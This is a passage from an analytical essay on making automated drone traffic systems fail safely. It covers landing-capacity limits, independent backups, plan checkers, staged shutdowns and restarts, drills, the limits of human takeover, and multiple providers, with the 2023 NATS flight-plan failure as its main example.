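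Nobody was hurt, and Amazon planned to resume flights two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* summarises the preliminary findings, which don't explain why the drones' own equipment failed to avoid the crane. Investigators could still find a fault in the software that interprets the drones' sensor data, but the evidence so far doesn't show an AI failure.

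### How many aircraft should be in the air

If the allocator fails and every drone has to land, the pads set a limit. Suppose the available pads can land r aircraft a minute and each aircraft can stay up for another T minutes. At most r × T can land before the batteries run out, so the number in the air, N, must satisfy

N ≤ r × T

With ten landings a minute and eight minutes of reserve, at most 80 drones can land safely. If 120 are flying, 40 will have no safe place to land in time, whatever order the software puts them in.

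The simple formula is optimistic because it assumes that the drones start landing at once and that every pad stays open. If operators take two minutes to notice the failure and redirect the drones, only six minutes remain and the limit falls to 60. If the same power cut also closes half the pads, the limit falls to 30.

It also assumes that all the drones have equal reserves. Suppose 40 drones have three minutes left and another 40 have 13. At ten landings a minute, only 30 can land in the first three minutes, so ten of the drones with low batteries will run out, even though the average reserve of eight minutes is long enough to land all 80. To land every drone in time, the number with t minutes or less remaining must be no more than r × t, for every time t. The best order is to land the drones with the least battery first, and for an unoccupied drone, remaining battery matters more than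 priority tier.

If landing pads and tracking still work, most drones can complete their flights, because their plans already spread out the landings. The limit on how many can land at once becomes critical when something disrupts those plans, such as a sudden storm or a depot closure that sends a whole fleet home at the same time.

The limit reduces capacity. If flights last 12 minutes on average, keeping no more than 80 aircraft in the air means launching at most 6.7 a minute, although the pads could handle ten. An operator could use the pads fully by fitting larger batteries, since having 12 minutes of reserve instead of eight would raise the limit to 120.

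The other option is to assign emergency landing sites, such as fenced fields or flat roofs, before take-off. Each single-drone site raises the limit by one, so 40 sites would cover the 40 drones left over in the first example. Each drone should store its site's location on board, because the network may be down when the drone needs to go there. No two drones must be assigned the same site, and somebody has to check that each site is still empty, because a car park that is clear at dawn may be full by 9 a.m.

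An allocator can enforce all this by refusing any launch that would leave more drones in the air than the pads and spare sites could receive in time.

### Backups that fail separately

Suppose a system and its backup are each down for one hour in every thousand, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for one hour in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a shared cause, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as long. Removing shared causes therefore usually reduces this overlap more than making either system slightly more reliable.

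Writing the backup's software separately helps, but less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, probably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Two models trained on the same traffic records may also share a weakness.

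NATS uses different software in its backups for radio and radar, but told the review that doing the same for flight plans would cost too much to develop and assure. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic provider that did. Cost is a reasonable argument against a full second system, but it would have been cheaper to stop the backup from accepting the flight plan that had just disabled the primary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that designers should have prevented this.

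An allocator's backup could be much simpler than the allocator itself. If a learned model for choosing routes fails, a fixed list of safe routes with fewer flights on each would keep some traffic moving. This would be less efficient but unlikely to fail for the same reason. The backup should also run in another building. After a contractor set fire to the FAA's Chicago center in September 2014, neighboring centers handled its traffic until it reopened in October.

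### Checking outputs without stopping everything

A separate program that checks every plan before it takes effect is also the main protection against unnoticed wrong answers. Besides overfilled sectors, it can check for two flights sharing a pad, outdated inputs and drones without enough battery. The British software had a check of this kind that kept nonsensical routes from reaching controllers, but one bad plan stopped the processing of all the others.

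NATS defended the shutdown, saying the software couldn't determine whether one flight plan or thousands were corrupt, so stopping and calling an engineer seemed the safest response. Frequentis Comsoft added that losing one message could corrupt later ones, because airlines send changes that build on the original plan. The review still concluded that the system should have been better able to set a bad plan aside.

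A threshold could reconcile the two views. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, or ten every ten minutes. The software could set aside each bad plan, along with later messages about the same flight, and shut down only if more than ten plans failed within ten minutes. At 800 plans an hour, it could keep running with about one bad plan in 13. On 28 August 2023, staff would have had to enter only one flight by hand.

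### Shutting down and starting again

The order in which parts of a system stop matters as much as the decision to stop it. For a drone network, a sensible order would be:

1. Stop new launches, apart from emergency flights that still have a safe place to land.
2. Keep the accepted plans as they are, so that no software rearranges flights with doubtful data.
3. Land the drones with the least battery first, and send any that won't fit to their assigned sites.
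4. Switch off forecasting, pricing and other functions that airborne drones don't need.
5. Keep tracking, communication and collision avoidance running until the last drone is down.

Operators have to test this order on the real system, because one part often depends on another in ways nobody remembers. During the British failure, staff couldn't readily verify an engineer's password because of the system's design. A network that switched off its login service in step four might lock out the people needed to finish step five.

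Restarting can repeat the failure if the cause is still in the queue, as NATS found. It can also create a new overload. Suppose a delivery network that normally launches five drones a minute stops for an hour, leaving 300 orders waiting. If the landing limit allows 6.7 launches a minute, only 1.7 a minute are available for the backlog, which takes three hours to clear. Launching all 300 at once would put nearly four times the safe number of drones in the air.

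A staged restart avoids this. The operator first runs the repaired system without letting it control flights, then opens one area at reduced traffic and adds others as long as the results stay normal. Cancelling orders that customers no longer want would shorten the queue. After NATS began easing its limits, it took more than two and a half hours to remove them, and airlines needed until the following weekend to get all the rerouted passengers home.

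### Drills

People discover many of these problems only when they rehearse. The Civil Aviation Authority review found that NATS's telephone conference system couldn't cope with the number of airlines and airports that needed information, and that a realistic test should have shown this beforehand. Some smaller airports and airlines learned of the failure from the news. A report on an earlier British outage, in December 2014, had described a significant lack of planning for major failures. The review recommended regular rehearsals across the industry, which are common practice in other sectors.

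A useful drill includes inconvenient conditions. The British failure happened when the engineer who could restart the system was at home, so a rehearsal on a weekday morning with every expert on site would not have revealed the main cause of delay. For a drone network, organisers could use a simulator to disconnect the allocator without warning, close half the landing pads and check whether every aircraft has somewhere to land. They could then repeat the exercise with a few real drones over empty land.

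### Whether people can take over

Plans for automated systems often make human control the last fallback. That fallback can work only if the staff can handle the traffic the software leaves them.

If each aircraft needs s seconds of a controller's attention in every m seconds, one controller can handle at most m / s aircraft. If each needs 20 seconds every three minutes, the limit is nine aircraft. A network with 80 drones in the air would then need nine controllers, and one with 120 would need 14.

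The controllers would also have to find out where everything was. One person spending ten seconds on each drone would need more than 13 minutes to locate all 80, but the drones' batteries last eight minutes. Nine controllers could do it in about a minute and a half if they were already at their desks, each with a separate area and a working connection to its drones. Delivery companies are unlikely to pay nine people to wait for a rare failure, and the controllers' skills would fade while they waited. Human takeover is therefore not a realistic safeguard for dense drone traffic, and the drones must be able to land without it.

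The British figures support the same conclusion for data processing. Manual entry handled less than a tenth of the usual volume. NATS estimated that reaching 80% by hand would take about 200 more staff through the busiest seven months of each year, cost £10.75 million a year, and introduce more typing errors. The review agreed that this wasn't justified. The financial case is closer than it sounds, because over seven to nine years the staff would cost as much as one failure on the scale of August 2023, which came almost nine years after the last major outage. But the extra staff would help with only one kind of failure, and setting bad flight plans aside would cost far less.

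SMART is a more favourable case because the FAA could, for now, go back to the old method. Planners in most of the country worked without SMART until 10 November 2026, and controllers still separate aircraft themselves. Going back may become harder if schedules come to depend on the software. If SMART eventually lets the FAA schedule 10% more flights through a busy region, losing it on a bad day would mean removing one flight in eleven at short notice. The FAA should measure each year how much traffic its staff can plan without SMART, and schedule no more than that unless another backup can handle the extra flights.

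### One provider or several

Airliners over a given area depend on one air traffic organisation, while UTM allows several companies to serve the same area. Dividing the traffic means each failure affects fewer drones. If one provider manages all 120 drones in the earlier example and fails, 40 have nowhere to land in time. If five providers manage 24 each, one failure leaves 24 to land, well within the limit of 80. Five equally reliable providers will have five times as many failures between them, so total disruption may not change, but five failures within the landing limit are much safer than one that exceeds it.

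That advantage disappears if the providers share software. InterUSS publishes open-source code for the index that providers use to find one another's plans, so competitors may well run the same program. More engineers examine shared code, and everyone gets the repairs. But a flaw in it could stop all five companies at once, just as one flaw stopped both of NATS's systems, so a regulator's list of five providers doesn't prove that the network has five independent systems.

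Using several providers also creates faults that a single provider would not have. Five providers form ten pairs that must exchange plans correctly, and the 17 participants in the FAA's evaluation could form as many as 136. In Britain, two systems that each worked as designed together kept restarting the same failure. L3Harris describes the November 2026 failure as a clash between two types of router. A common standard and shared tests reduce the risk, though they can't cover every combination of software versions.

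Cost is a reason to have fewer providers. If running a safe service costs $3 million a year whatever its size, and a region has 10 million flights a year, a single provider has to recover 30 cents a flight, while five providers sharing the flights equally each have to recover $1.50 a flight. Small providers under that pressure may cut back on the night engineers they would need in an emergency.

For a busy city, two or three providers that use different software for the most important functions seem better than a single provider or a dozen running the same code. Each operator would need a standing agreement with a second provider and should practise switching to it. In a small town with 20 drones in the air and room for all of them to land, one provider with a simple backup is probably enough.

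However many providers there are, they need a common rule for when one of them stops communicating. The others should treat its accepted plans as still in force until every flight in them is due to have landed, plus a margin for wind. If they released that airspace right away, they could send new flights into drones they can no longer see.
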